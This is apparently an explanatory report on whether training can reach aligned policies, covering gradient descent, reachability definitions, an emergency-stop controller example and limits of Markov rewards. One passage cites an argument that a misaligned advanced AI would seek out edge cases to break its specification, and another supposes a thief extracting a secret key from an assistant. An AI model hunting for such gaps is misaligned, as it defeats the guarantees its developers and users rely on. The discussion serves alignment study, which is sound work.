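# Whether a training procedure can reach every specified aligned policy

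## Policies, training and specifications

In machine learning, engineers obtain a program's behaviour from data instead of writing it as instructions. They set up a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, show it examples or score its outputs, and run an algorithm that changes the numbers until the results improve. Most AI systems in wide use today, including the language models behind chatbots, are built this way. A developer usually wants the finished system to satisfy some condition, such as never leaking a password or keeping an aircraft clear of other aircraft. A developer writing software by hand can try to write the condition into the code, but one who trains a system controls only the training and gets whatever behaviour it produces. The subject here is whether that behaviour can satisfy the condition and how anyone would know.

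### Policies and parameters

A policy is a rule that maps each input or situation to an output, or to a probability for each possible output. A thermostat's policy might be to turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off otherwise. A chess player's policy gives a move for each position. For a language model, the input is the text so far, and the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The model produces a whole answer by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*).

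The definition concerns behaviour only. Two systems with quite different insides have the same policy if they respond alike to every input.

Nearly all the systems at issue compute their policies with a neural network, a stack of layers of simple units ("neurons") in which each layer passes numbers on to the next. Every connection between two neurons has a strength, its weight. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, writes one layer as

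$$x \mapsto f(Ax + b),$$

where $x$ is the list of incoming numbers, the table $A$ holds the weights, $b$ holds one added constant per neuron, and $f$ is some fixed simple function. A common choice of $f$ replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest alone. The weights and constants together are the network's parameters. Once they have definite values, the network has a definite policy.

Bollig gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes two numbers, passes them through three neurons and returns one number, so it has 13 parameters. Under one setting of the 13 it computes

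$$\max(x_1 - x_2, 0) + \max(x_2, 0) - \max(-x_2, 0),$$

which equals the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for every possible pair. A second setting, full of untidy decimals, returns 3.049 for the pair (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). That looks like a slightly sloppy version of the same thing. But the pair (100, 0), worked through the same 13 numbers, comes out at about 107.9. The two settings share a structure and compute different policies, and three reassuring outputs did not reveal how different. The reverse also happens: swap two of the middle neurons in the first network, along with their connections, and the list of parameters changes while the policy stays exactly as it was.

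According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), language models have from millions to over a trillion parameters. Nobody could set that many by hand.

### Loss, gradient descent and chance

Training chooses the values instead. It needs a measure of how badly the network is doing, and that measure is the loss: a single number, computed from the network's outputs on some data, which is lower when the outputs are better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes training in everyday terms as adjusting the connections between neurons when the model makes mistakes. Gradient descent is the usual way to do the adjusting. For each parameter the algorithm works out how the loss would change if that parameter went up a little. This list of slopes is the gradient. The algorithm then moves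 every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single parameter, $w$, and is trained on one example, in which the input 2 should give 6. The loss is the squared error, $(2w - 6)^2$. If $w$ starts at 1, the loss is 16 and its slope is −16. With a step size of 0.05, gradient descent moves $w$ to 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step moves $w$ to 2.28 and reduces the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring $w$ closer to 3, the only value at which the loss is zero. A large network, by contrast, has a vast number of parameter settings that would do about equally well on its training data. Which of them gradient descent finds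 can depend on the starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

The result of training depends partly on chance. Training a network from scratch normally begins with random parameters, and the algorithm estimates the gradient from one small batch of examples at a time, in a randomly shuffled order. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) lists other sources of variation: random alterations to the training examples, dropout (switching off randomly chosen neurons during training), and effects of the hardware and software libraries. So a developer who runs the same procedure twice should expect two somewhat different networks.

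*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, across five training runs of a 300-million-parameter language model that differed only in starting parameters and data order, the final loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008. This is a narrow spread, but the loss is an average over a great deal of text, so two models with nearly equal losses may still answer a particular question differently. It is therefore safest here to think of a training procedure as returning one of a range of policies, some more probable than others.

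### Three stages of training

Developers train language models in stages, often changing the data and the loss function between them. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the field calls a combination of these stages a "recipe". Below, "recipe" refers more broadly to everything the developer chooses for a training run, including the architecture, starting point, data, rewards, settings and budget.

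Pretraining comes first. The network goes through an enormous body of text, commonly 5 to 50 trillion tokens by Lambert's figures, and predicts each token from the ones before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right],$$

the average, over the texts $x$ in the data, of the summed log-probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. With a minus sign in front, this is the loss. The chess learner at this stage reads through millions of recorded games, brilliant and dreadful alike, and practises guessing the next move. The result is a base model, which continues text in whatever vein it finds. Lambert's example is the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A base model supplied the name and then ran on to the governor of Florida and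 a senator from Arizona, as if filling out a list. A model from the same size class, after further training, answered the question and stopped at the president's dates in office.

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for part of that change. People collect prompts with good responses, and training raises the probability of those responses token by token. A primer on these later stages from PyTorch, a machine-learning library project, compares this to training on the games of former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen and making the learner follow his move at every step.

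In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from scores on its own outputs rather than from example answers. A language model generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The score, or reward, can come from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. For mathematics and code, it can come from checking the answer or running tests. When the scores stand in for human preferences, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward if the model moves too far from the one RL started with, because the scores only approximate what people like.

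PyTorch's primer uses the example of a chess learner who can't surpass Magnus Carlsen by only imitating him, but could through practice. It is less clear whether the same is true of language models. For Lambert, the core question about large-scale RL is whether it teaches new abilities or draws out ones the base model already had.

### Specifications

A specification is a stated condition that a policy either meets or fails. A loss ranks policies from better to worse, and training lowers it, but a policy with a very low loss can still fail the specification. For example, Bollig's second setting has small errors on the three pairs he lists but fails the specification "returns the larger of the two numbers".

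A specification can require safety, performance or fairness, among other properties. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) gives the safety requirement that "the system must never enter an unsafe state" and the performance requirement that the system reach a desired state within a given time. Bollig gives a fairness requirement for a network that grants loans, which is that any two applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender, must get the same decision.

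The most important distinction is between worst-case and average-case conditions. Suppose a company puts an assistant on its website, and the assistant's instructions contain a secret key to the customer database. The company might require that the assistant never reveal the key. This is a worst-case condition because it covers every message anyone could send, and a single message that extracts the key breaks it. The company might also require that the assistant be wrong in under 1% of cases. This is an average-case condition, which allows failures if they are rare enough. If a million customers each ask one question, the assistant could give nearly 10,000 of them a wrong answer and still meet this condition.

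An average-case condition must specify a distribution, meaning how often each kind of message occurs. An assistant that is wrong in 0.5% of English messages and 20% of Finnish ones passes or fails depending on the share of messages in Finnish. A worst-case condition needs no distribution, but it must specify which inputs are possible. A language model that draws tokens at random from its output probabilities usually can't meet a condition that it never print the key, because its last step normally gives every token a probability above zero. Any message therefore has some chance, however small, of producing the key. A condition that such a model could meet limits that chance for every message, for example to one in a billion. This is still a worst-case condition over messages, because the probability concerns only the model's own random draws.

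Engineers of physical machines face the same choice. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a study of guarantees for computer-controlled machines, contrasts a limit on the probability of a collision with a fixed bound that involves no probability. It finds that published guarantees often omit the probabilities.

Whether a developer needs a condition on average or worst-case behavior depends on who supplies the inputs. For many ordinary products, only the average matters, but an average can hide a failure that an attacker would look for. If the assistant reveals the key in response to one peculiar message that makes up a ten-millionth of ordinary traffic, its average performance will barely change, but a thief would search for that message. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that an advanced AI system with objectives contrary to human values would itself seek out such edge cases,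 making every deployment a worst case. This argument assumes that the system has such objectives, which the thief example does not require.

An aligned policy here means one that meets the given specification, and usually a great many policies do. An assistant can keep the key secret whether it is curt or chatty, and whether it writes in English or Finnish. An assistant that replies to every message with a blank line also keeps the key secret. Adding the 1% condition rules out that assistant, if a blank reply counts as wrong, but still leaves a great many policies. One exception is the specification in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which requires the output of an aircraft collision-avoidance network to match a lookup table in every state of a finite set, so exactly one policy is acceptable on those states.

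Writing a good specification is a further problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes three difficulties: people disagree about what an AI system should do (normative), they cannot always tell what they want or what an action will lead to (epistemic), and they change their minds (dynamic). Even an uncontroversial aim can be hard to state exactly. Bollig remarks that anyone who could write down precisely when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a neural network to find out. The rest of this report takes the specification as given and deals only with meeting it.

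### Describing a policy, representing it and getting it from training

A policy can be easy to describe but impossible for a given network to carry out. For example, no setting of Bollig's 13 parameters computes the rule "Return the product of the two numbers" for all pairs, because that network can only join flat pieces together and the graph of a product is curved. The network can represent the rule "Return the larger of the two numbers", because at least one setting computes it exactly.

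Training may not find such a setting, even though it exists. A developer who starts from random parameters and runs gradient descent on a few thousand examples might get a policy that returns the exact maximum, one that comes very close, or one that fits the examples but fails on pairs like (100, 0). *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (Shu, 2026) similarly distinguishes the candidates that exist in principle, those a search can reach, and the one it returns. Roughly, a policy is reachable if some training procedure available to the developer would produce it, but an exact definition must also specify a tolerance and a probability.

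The network may be unable to represent some aligned policies. It may be able to represent others that training can't produce, and still others may be easy to produce by training. The question is whether training can produce every policy that meets a given specification, or at least one. It is also whether the developer can say beforehand how to get such a policy and tell afterwards that the training worked.

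## What it means for training to reach a policy

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave an early definition of reachability in AI safety research in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked when training would produce a network that itself runs a search, as a chess program does when it compares possible moves. Such a network might score very well, but gradient descent has to get there in small steps. They call a learned algorithm reachable if a path leads to it along which performance rises approximately monotonically, that is, with small setbacks at most. A search procedure could fail this condition because a half-built one may be no more useful than none. They expect a lot to depend on how large a setback training can get past.

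This definition concerns algorithms, meaning the internal workings of a network, whereas a specification concerns only the policy. The definition also requires only that a downhill path exists. Gradient descent may not take that path, since many downhill paths may start from the same parameters and it follows only one.

### Two definitions from 2026

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, define reachability by the results of training. They fix a checkpoint $\theta_0$ (a saved state of a partly trained model), a family $\mathfrak{A}$ of training procedures, a budget $B$ and a measure of task performance $J$. Reachability is then

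$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathfrak{A}} \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0; U))\big],$$

where $U$ stands for the chance events in training. In words, it is the highest expected score that the permitted procedures can attain from that checkpoint within the budget. Current performance is a poor guide to it. Two checkpoints of OLMo, an openly published language model, both scored 3.5% on a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Nobody can try every procedure in a large family, so the expected score from any one of them gives only a lower bound on reachability.

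Reachability in this sense is a score, and a good score, like a low loss, doesn't guarantee that a policy meets its specification. An expected score also doesn't show how much runs differ. In one experiment by Mao and colleagues that rewarded answers at random, accuracy rose by an average of 26.8 percentage points from 13.5%. Four of the eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%, accounted for most of that gain.

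Shu takes a different approach and splits the shortfall of a search into three parts. Let $C$ be a cost, with lower being better. Let $x^*$ be the best candidate of all, $x_H^*$ the best one the network can represent, $x_R^*$ the best one the search can reach, and $\hat{x}$ the one it returns. Then

$$C(\hat{x}) - C(x^*) = \underbrace{C(x_H^*) - C(x^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{C(x_R^*) - C(x_H^*)}_{\text{reachability}} + \underbrace{C(\hat{x}) - C(x_R^*)}_{\text{search}}.$$

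The equation is simple, but it separates gaps that have different remedies. A richer network closes the approximation gap, a better starting point or wider exploration closes the reachability gap, and more careful optimisation closes the search gap. In a benchmark with 101 candidates, where Shu could compute the true optimum, a greedy local search reached the valley containing it in about 21% of trials. Random sampling from all the candidates reached that valley in 99% of trials, though it found the exact optimum in only 37%. The greedy method was usually in the wrong valley, so more careful local search would not have helped it.

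Shu counts a candidate as reachable if the search has any chance of visiting it, and offers a stricter version that requires a probability of at least $\alpha$. Neither version requires the search to return the candidate as its final result. A training run can pass through an aligned policy and leave it again, as in the example below.

### A working definition

The definition used from here on borrows the fixed set of procedures from Mao and colleagues and the probability threshold from Shu, and applies them to the policy that training returns. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of permitted recipes, and let $\pi_r$ be the policy that a run of recipe $r$ returns, which varies from run to run. A policy $\pi$ is reachable, with tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, if some $r$ in $\mathcal{R}$ satisfies

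$$\Pr\big[d(\pi_r, \pi) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two policies are. With $\delta = 0.01$, at least 99% of runs must end within $\varepsilon$ of the target.

If $d$ is the average difference over messages, a website assistant that reveals its key in response to one rare message is extremely close to one that never does. For a worst-case specification, $d$ should instead be the largest difference over all possible messages. Even then, a policy that only just meets its specification can be close to policies that fail it.

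### What the developer may vary

Whether a policy is reachable depends heavily on what $\mathcal{R}$ contains. If any starting point is allowed, the question becomes trivial. *One-shot Machine Teaching* (2022) gives a lemma that, for any target model and any fixed set of training examples, some starting point leads to the target in a single update. For the one-parameter model from earlier, trained to turn the input 2 into 6, one step of gradient descent takes $w$ to $0.6w + 1.2$. A developer can make that step end at $w = 100$, a terrible value for this task, just by choosing to start at about 164.7. A useful definition therefore restricts the starting point, for instance to random parameters or to a particular base model.

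Machine teaching studies how to choose training data so that a known learner ends up with a known target. It varies only the data. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares this to sending a coded message, with the training set as the code and the learning algorithm as the decoder. Suppose the target is a cut-off between 0 and 1, with points below it labelled 0 and points above it labelled 1. A learner given random examples needs around 1,000 to locate the cut-off to within 0.001, while a teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two, one just below it and one just above.

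The data needed to teach a rule depend on the learner. For the rule "multiply by 3", the single example 2 → 6 is enough for ordinary least squares, which picks the multiplier with the smallest squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty, $\lambda$ times the square of the multiplier, which pulls the result towards zero. With $\lambda = 1$, it learns 2.4 from the same example. A hundred copies of the example bring it to about 2.993, which is within a tolerance of 0.01, but no number of copies brings it to exactly 3. If the teacher may give a false label, the single example 2 → 7.5 makes ridge regression return exactly 3. So whether training can reach the multiplier 3 depends on the tolerance and on whether the labels must be true.

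The order of the training data can also matter. *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (2018) treats training as a control problem, in which each example is an input that changes the model, and looks for the shortest sequence of examples that takes a learner from a given start to a given target.

In reinforcement learning, the developer may be able to vary only the reward. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) analyses a designer who alters the rewards in a small, fully known environment. The agent may then adopt any policy whose expected reward is within a fixed margin of the best. The designer wants to change the original rewards as little as possible, but must ensure that every such policy takes only admissible actions in the states it visits. This requirement is an example of containment, the property that every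 policy a recipe can return is aligned.

All this work on teaching, except that of Banihashem and colleagues, starts from a known target. Zhu and colleagues ask why anyone would teach a learner something the teacher already has, and answer that some targets can be conveyed only through examples. A geologist, for instance, can't put her knowledge of rocks directly into a student's head. With software, a developer who already has a network that computes the target policy can copy its parameters, and one who can only run the target can use it to label as many training inputs as the budget allows. In both cases, the developer only has to transfer a known policy. But a developer who wants an aligned system usually has only a specification, and has to find a policy that meets it. Counting "start from a finished copy" as a permitted recipe would ignore the difficulty of finding that policy.

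### Coverage, existence, identification and verification

Let $A$ be the set of aligned policies. Four claims about training and $A$ are easy to confuse:

- Coverage: every policy in $A$ is reachable.
- Existence: some permitted recipe returns a policy in $A$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$.
- Identification: the developer can name such a recipe before training.
- Verification: the developer can establish, for a given trained system, that its policy is in $A$.

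In symbols, coverage and existence are

$$\forall \pi \in A \;\; \exists r \in \mathcal{R}: \; \Pr[d(\pi_r, \pi) \le \varepsilon] \ge 1 - \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists r \in \mathcal{R}: \; \Pr[\pi_r \in A] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Coverage implies existence if $A$ contains at least one policy whose neighbours within $\varepsilon$ are also aligned, which is a mild condition. Without that condition, training could produce policies close to every aligned policy without producing an aligned one.

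Existence doesn't imply coverage, or even that any individual aligned policy is reachable. Suppose a recipe always returns an assistant that protects the key, but the wording of its other answers depends on the random starting parameters. If a million such assistants are equally likely and differ from one another by more than $\varepsilon$, each has a one in a million chance of being returned, far below 99%. The developer is certain to get an aligned assistant but can't choose which one.

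A developer who correctly identifies a working recipe has shown that one exists, but a recipe can exist without the developer being able to identify it. In ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$, for example, the example 2 → 7.5 teaches the multiplier 3 when $\lambda = 1$, and 2 → 9 teaches it when $\lambda = 2$. A suitable training set exists either way, but a teacher who doesn't know $\lambda$ can't tell which to use. Zhu and colleagues note that when $\lambda$ is uncertain, no finite training set teaches the target exactly. The teacher may still be able to estimate $\lambda$ by asking the learner for predictions along the way.

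Even when nothing is unknown, the two claims can differ because computing power is limited. Banihashem and colleagues prove that their reward problem has an optimal solution whenever at least one admissible policy exists. They also prove that finding even an approximately optimal solution is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. The difficulty comes from having to limit changes to the rewards. A designer who can change them freely can pick one admissible policy and assign high rewards to its actions. Under a tight limit, however, even deciding whether any permitted reward works can be computationally infeasible.

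Verification is independent of the other claims. A single verified system shows that its recipe can produce an aligned policy, but not how often it does. A developer may also know that a recipe succeeds in 99% of runs and still be unable to tell whether the latest run was one of the failures.

If a recipe succeeds in only 5% of independent runs, a developer with a sound and complete verifier can train repeatedly until a system passes. The chance of at least one success in 90 runs is $1 - 0.95^{90}$, or about 99%. For a developer who can budget for 90 runs, "train until one passes" is therefore itself a recipe that can be named in advance. The verifier must be sound, because repeated attempts give a misaligned system more chances to pass an unsound one. A developer who has proved containment for a recipe doesn't need to check the individual systems.

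### An example with three bits

A made-up example shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. A factory machine has a controller that reads three bits. Bits 1 and 2 come from buttons held by two operators, and bit 3 comes from an emergency stop. The controller outputs 1 to run the machine and 0 to keep it off. The specification is "output 0 whenever bit 3 is 1". There are eight possible inputs, so there are $2^8 = 256$ policies. The specification fixes the output on four inputs and leaves the other four free, so $2^4 = 16$ policies comply.

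The controller is a single threshold unit, which outputs 1 if

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3 + b > 0$$

and 0 otherwise. Some setting of $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3$ and $b$ produces each of 104 of the 256 policies. Those 104 include 14 of the 16 that comply. A strongly negative $w_3$ forces the output to 0 whenever someone presses the stop, which leaves the unit to handle the two buttons when the stop is off. There it can follow every rule except two: "run if exactly one button is down", known as exclusive-or, and its opposite. Exclusive-or would need $w_1 + b$ and $w_2 + b$ to be positive, so that their sum, $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$, is positive. It would also need $b$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b$ to be zero or less, which makes the same sum zero or less. The opposite rule leads to a similar contradiction.

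Coverage therefore fails under any training method. Existence holds even before training, because a unit with all its numbers at zero never runs the machine and so complies. But that unit is as useless as the assistant that answers every message with a blank line. The factory also wants the machine to run if and only if both buttons are down and the stop is off. Exactly one of the 16 compliant policies does this, and the unit can represent it.

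Suppose the developer records how the machine should behave during a normal week in which nobody presses the stop. The training data are the four inputs with bit 3 at 0, labelled "bit 1 AND bit 2". Any setting that fits these labels has positive $w_1$ and $w_2$, and only six of the unit's policies fit them. These six differ only in what they do when the stop is on.

| Behaviour when bit 3 is 1 | (0,0,1) | (1,0,1) | (0,1,1) | (1,1,1) | Complies |
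|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Run if both buttons are down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Run if button 1 is down | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Run if button 2 is down | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Run if either button is down | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Always run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

To train the unit by gradient descent, the developer needs a loss with a useful slope, which a sudden jump from 0 to 1 doesn't have. The usual remedy is to turn the weighted sum $s$ into a probability, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, and to penalise the unit for giving the correct label a low probability. The slope of this loss with respect to $w_i$ is

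$$\sum (p - y)\, x_i,$$

summed over the examples, where $y$ is the correct label. Since $x_3$ is 0 in all four examples, the slope for $w_3$ is exactly zero at every step. Starting from zero with a step size of 1, four steps take $w_1$ and $w_2$ to about 0.90 and $b$ to about −1.73, and leave $w_3$ at 0. The unit now gets all four training examples right. On (1,1,1) its weighted sum is about 0.07, so it runs the machine with the emergency stop pressed, and further training on these data will never move $w_3$.

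For the first three steps, the unit kept the machine off on every input and so met the specification. The step that made it fit the data also made it violate the specification. A path of the kind that Hubinger and colleagues describe did lead to the compliant policy, since lowering $w_3$ never raises the training loss. Gradient descent doesn't follow that path because the loss doesn't change with $w_3$, which makes the gradient for that weight zero. With random starting weights, the result would depend on the initial value of $w_3$ and the length of training. The weight $w_3$ would stay at its initial value, while the sum for two pressed buttons would keep growing and eventually outweigh it.

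*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies the general case, in which one bit keeps the same value throughout training, and calls it the canonical holdout. If that value is 1, then any two functions that differ by $(1 - x_i)\Delta(x)$ fit the data equally well, whatever $\Delta$ is. The paper codes bits as +1 and −1, so a frozen bit acts like a second copy of the constant $b$ and its weight does change. The factory controller still runs the machine on (1,1,1), however, because the weight and the constant start at zero, change by equal amounts in opposite directions, and cancel when the stop bit flips.

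Abbe and colleagues prove that some simple networks tend to choose the fit that relies least on products of many bits, and they observe the same tendency in experiments with transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that such a fit ignores any bit that never varied in training. For the controller, this would mean ignoring the emergency stop. The tendency isn't universal, however. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a transformer trained to compute the AND of 20 bits, five of which had no bearing on the answer during training. It was right on 100% of test inputs in which one of those five could be 0.

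The developer can avoid relying on such tendencies by adding one example, (1,1,1) → 0, which rules out every policy in the table except the compliant one. The target is then the only hypothesis that fits the data, which *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) describes as the classic criterion for successful teaching. Any method that fits all five examples now returns the right policy, and gradient descent with small enough steps does so from any starting point. The new recipe gives existence and identification, as well as containment once training has run long enough to fit the data.

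One of the five examples, (0,0,0), is redundant, because the other labels already force the correct output there. The remaining four are the fewest possible, because singling out a threshold policy that depends on $n$ bits takes at least $n + 1$ labelled examples, according to *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018). A lookup table, which can hold any of the 256 policies, would need all eight labelled examples.

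The same restriction also makes verification easier. Suppose an inspector receives a threshold unit and knows that it behaves correctly on the four inputs with the stop off. Both button weights must then be positive, so (1,1,1) gives the highest sum of any input with the stop on. If the unit outputs 0 there, it also outputs 0 on the other three, so one test is enough to verify the unit. For a lookup table with the same known behaviour, the inspector would have to test all four inputs with the stop on. The restriction prevents the factory's controller from following exclusive-or, but it makes the controller easier to train correctly and to check.

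### What a safety guarantee needs

A developer can guarantee that a system will meet its specification only if some recipe yields an aligned policy (existence) and the developer knows which recipe does (identification). Verification can strengthen the guarantee by catching failed runs. It can also provide identification when the recipe is to train until a system passes. The guarantee doesn't require coverage. The factory never wanted the two compliant policies that its unit can't represent, so it loses nothing without them.

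A proof that training can't produce every aligned policy leaves open whether it can produce at least one. To rule out a guarantee that training will produce an aligned policy, a proof would have to show that no permitted recipe reliably does so, or that nobody can know which recipe does. Proving that some setting of the parameters is safe, or that some training set leads to such a setting, isn't enough to provide that guarantee, because it doesn't tell the developer which recipe to run.

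Coverage matters when the specification allows few policies. The aircraft collision-avoidance network has only one acceptable policy on its listed states, so a training procedure that can't reach that policy can't meet the specification. If the factory wanted its machine to run only when exactly one button is down and the stop is off, its specification would also allow just one policy, and the threshold unit couldn't learn it from any data.

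Reaching every aligned policy also matters when several specifications apply at once, because training may be able to reach policies that meet each one separately but none that meets them all. Suppose one manager requires the machine to run whenever exactly one button is down and the stop is off. Another requires it to stay off when neither button or both buttons are down. The unit can obey the emergency stop and satisfy either manager, but not both, because their combined requirements amount to exclusive-or, which it can't compute. If training could reach every policy that obeys the stop, this conflict couldn't arise, because any policy that met all the requirements would be reachable.

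*Position* (2025) states informally that no procedure for training on human feedback whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem can both closely represent the values of a very large population and stay robust to a very rich set of disturbances. This claim concerns populations and sets of disturbances that grow without limit, so it doesn't settle whether the two requirements conflict at any particular size.

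Finally, the factory may change the specification. If the machine should now run when either or both buttons are down, the developer can change two labels, retrain the same unit, and still certify it with the single test on (1,1,1). If it should instead run only when exactly one button is down, no relabelling will help, and the developer has to replace the unit with a larger network. The old one-test certificate no longer applies, because it relied on both button weights being positive.

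## Policies a network cannot represent or gradient descent does not find

The factory's threshold unit couldn't compute exclusive-or. A larger network could, but training it may still fail to produce a given aligned policy. The developer's reward may be unable to favour the aligned policies over the rest, the network may have no parameter setting that computes the policy, or gradient descent may fail to find a setting that exists. Researchers have proved limits of all three kinds. These limits often rule out coverage but do much less to rule out existence.

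### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Much of reinforcement learning assumes the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this idea for the usual kind of reward. An agent moves between finitely many states by choosing actions. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and not on how the agent got there. The value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected total reward from the starting state $s_0$, with later rewards counting for less:

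$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1.

Abel and colleagues consider three ways a designer can state a task: giving a set of acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all tie for the highest value and every other policy scores lower. It expresses a ranking if the values are in the same order. For each way of stating a task, they prove that some task in some environment has no Markov reward that expresses it.

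Their main counterexample has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions. Write $\pi_{12}$ for the policy that takes action 1 in $s_0$ and action 2 in $s_1$. The task is to use each action in exactly one state, so $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ are acceptable, and $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ are not. In a simple version, every action takes the agent to the other state. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the rewards for the two actions in $s_0$, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ those in $s_1$. The value of $\pi_{ij}$ is then $(x_i + \gamma y_j)/(1 - \gamma^2)$, and whatever the rewards are,

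$$V(\pi_{12}) + V(\pi_{21}) = V(\pi_{11}) + V(\pi_{22}).$$

If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. The same contradiction kept the threshold unit from computing exclusive-or. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the way actions lead from state to state doesn't remove it.

Real specifications can have this form. Under Bollig's fairness requirement for loans, a lender may approve both of two applicants who differ only in gender, or reject both. A reward that scores each decision separately can't make those two policies, and no others, the best, for the reason just given.

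A developer who needs only one acceptable policy has an easier task. A reward of 1 for action 1 in $s_0$ and for action 2 in $s_1$, and 0 otherwise, makes $\pi_{12}$ the best policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. One such reward gives a point whenever the agent takes the action that the chosen policy would take. The developer must already know the policy to write this reward, so it transfers a known policy, as machine teaching does.

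An optimal policy may also tie with others. In another example from Abel and colleagues, the agent never reaches $s_1$, so $\pi_{21}$ and $\pi_{22}$ get the same value under every reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) traces the tie in this example to the unreached state. The tie is harmless if the agent will never visit that state, but if the state is only missing from training, like the pressed emergency stop in the factory's data, the tied policies may behave differently in use.

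Skalse and Abate prefer to define a task as a ranking of all policies, because training in complex environments seldom finds the best one. The reward for $\pi_{12}$ shows why the full ranking matters. Without discounting, $\pi_{12}$ earns 2 points for each pass through the two states, the unacceptable policies $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ earn 1, and $\pi_{21}$, the other acceptable policy, earns 0. If training stops short of the optimum, this reward ranks both unacceptable policies above an acceptable one.

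Abel and colleagues also examined how common inexpressible tasks are. For each setting of a small environment, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the policies within a set became less alike. Random sets are probably harder to express than sets people would choose, because real specifications tend to group similar behaviours.

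For small environments whose workings the designer knows, an efficient algorithm finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Abel and colleagues tried it on a grid containing a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm quickly found an acceptable policy with the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the policies it learned fell slightly short of matching an acceptable one on average. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them, so the designer does need to know the environment.

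### Other ways to state an objective

Some tasks that a single reward cannot express are easy to express with two. In the two-state example, one reward could count the uses of action 1 and another the uses of action 2. Of the four policies, only $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ meet the requirement that each count be at least 1. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards can specify that set in this way.

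Memory also helps. If the agent's state includes the action it took in $s_0$, a reward can favor a different action in $s_1$. Reward machines provide this memory by tracking which stage of a task the agent has reached. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a simulated office that must complete sub-tasks in a fixed order and earns 1, 2 and 10 points for them. A language model already has this kind of memory within a conversation because its input is the whole text so far, so a reward for its next token can depend on everything before it. But the loan rule compares two conversations, and a reward that scores them one at a time still can't express it. The developer would have to score the pair together.

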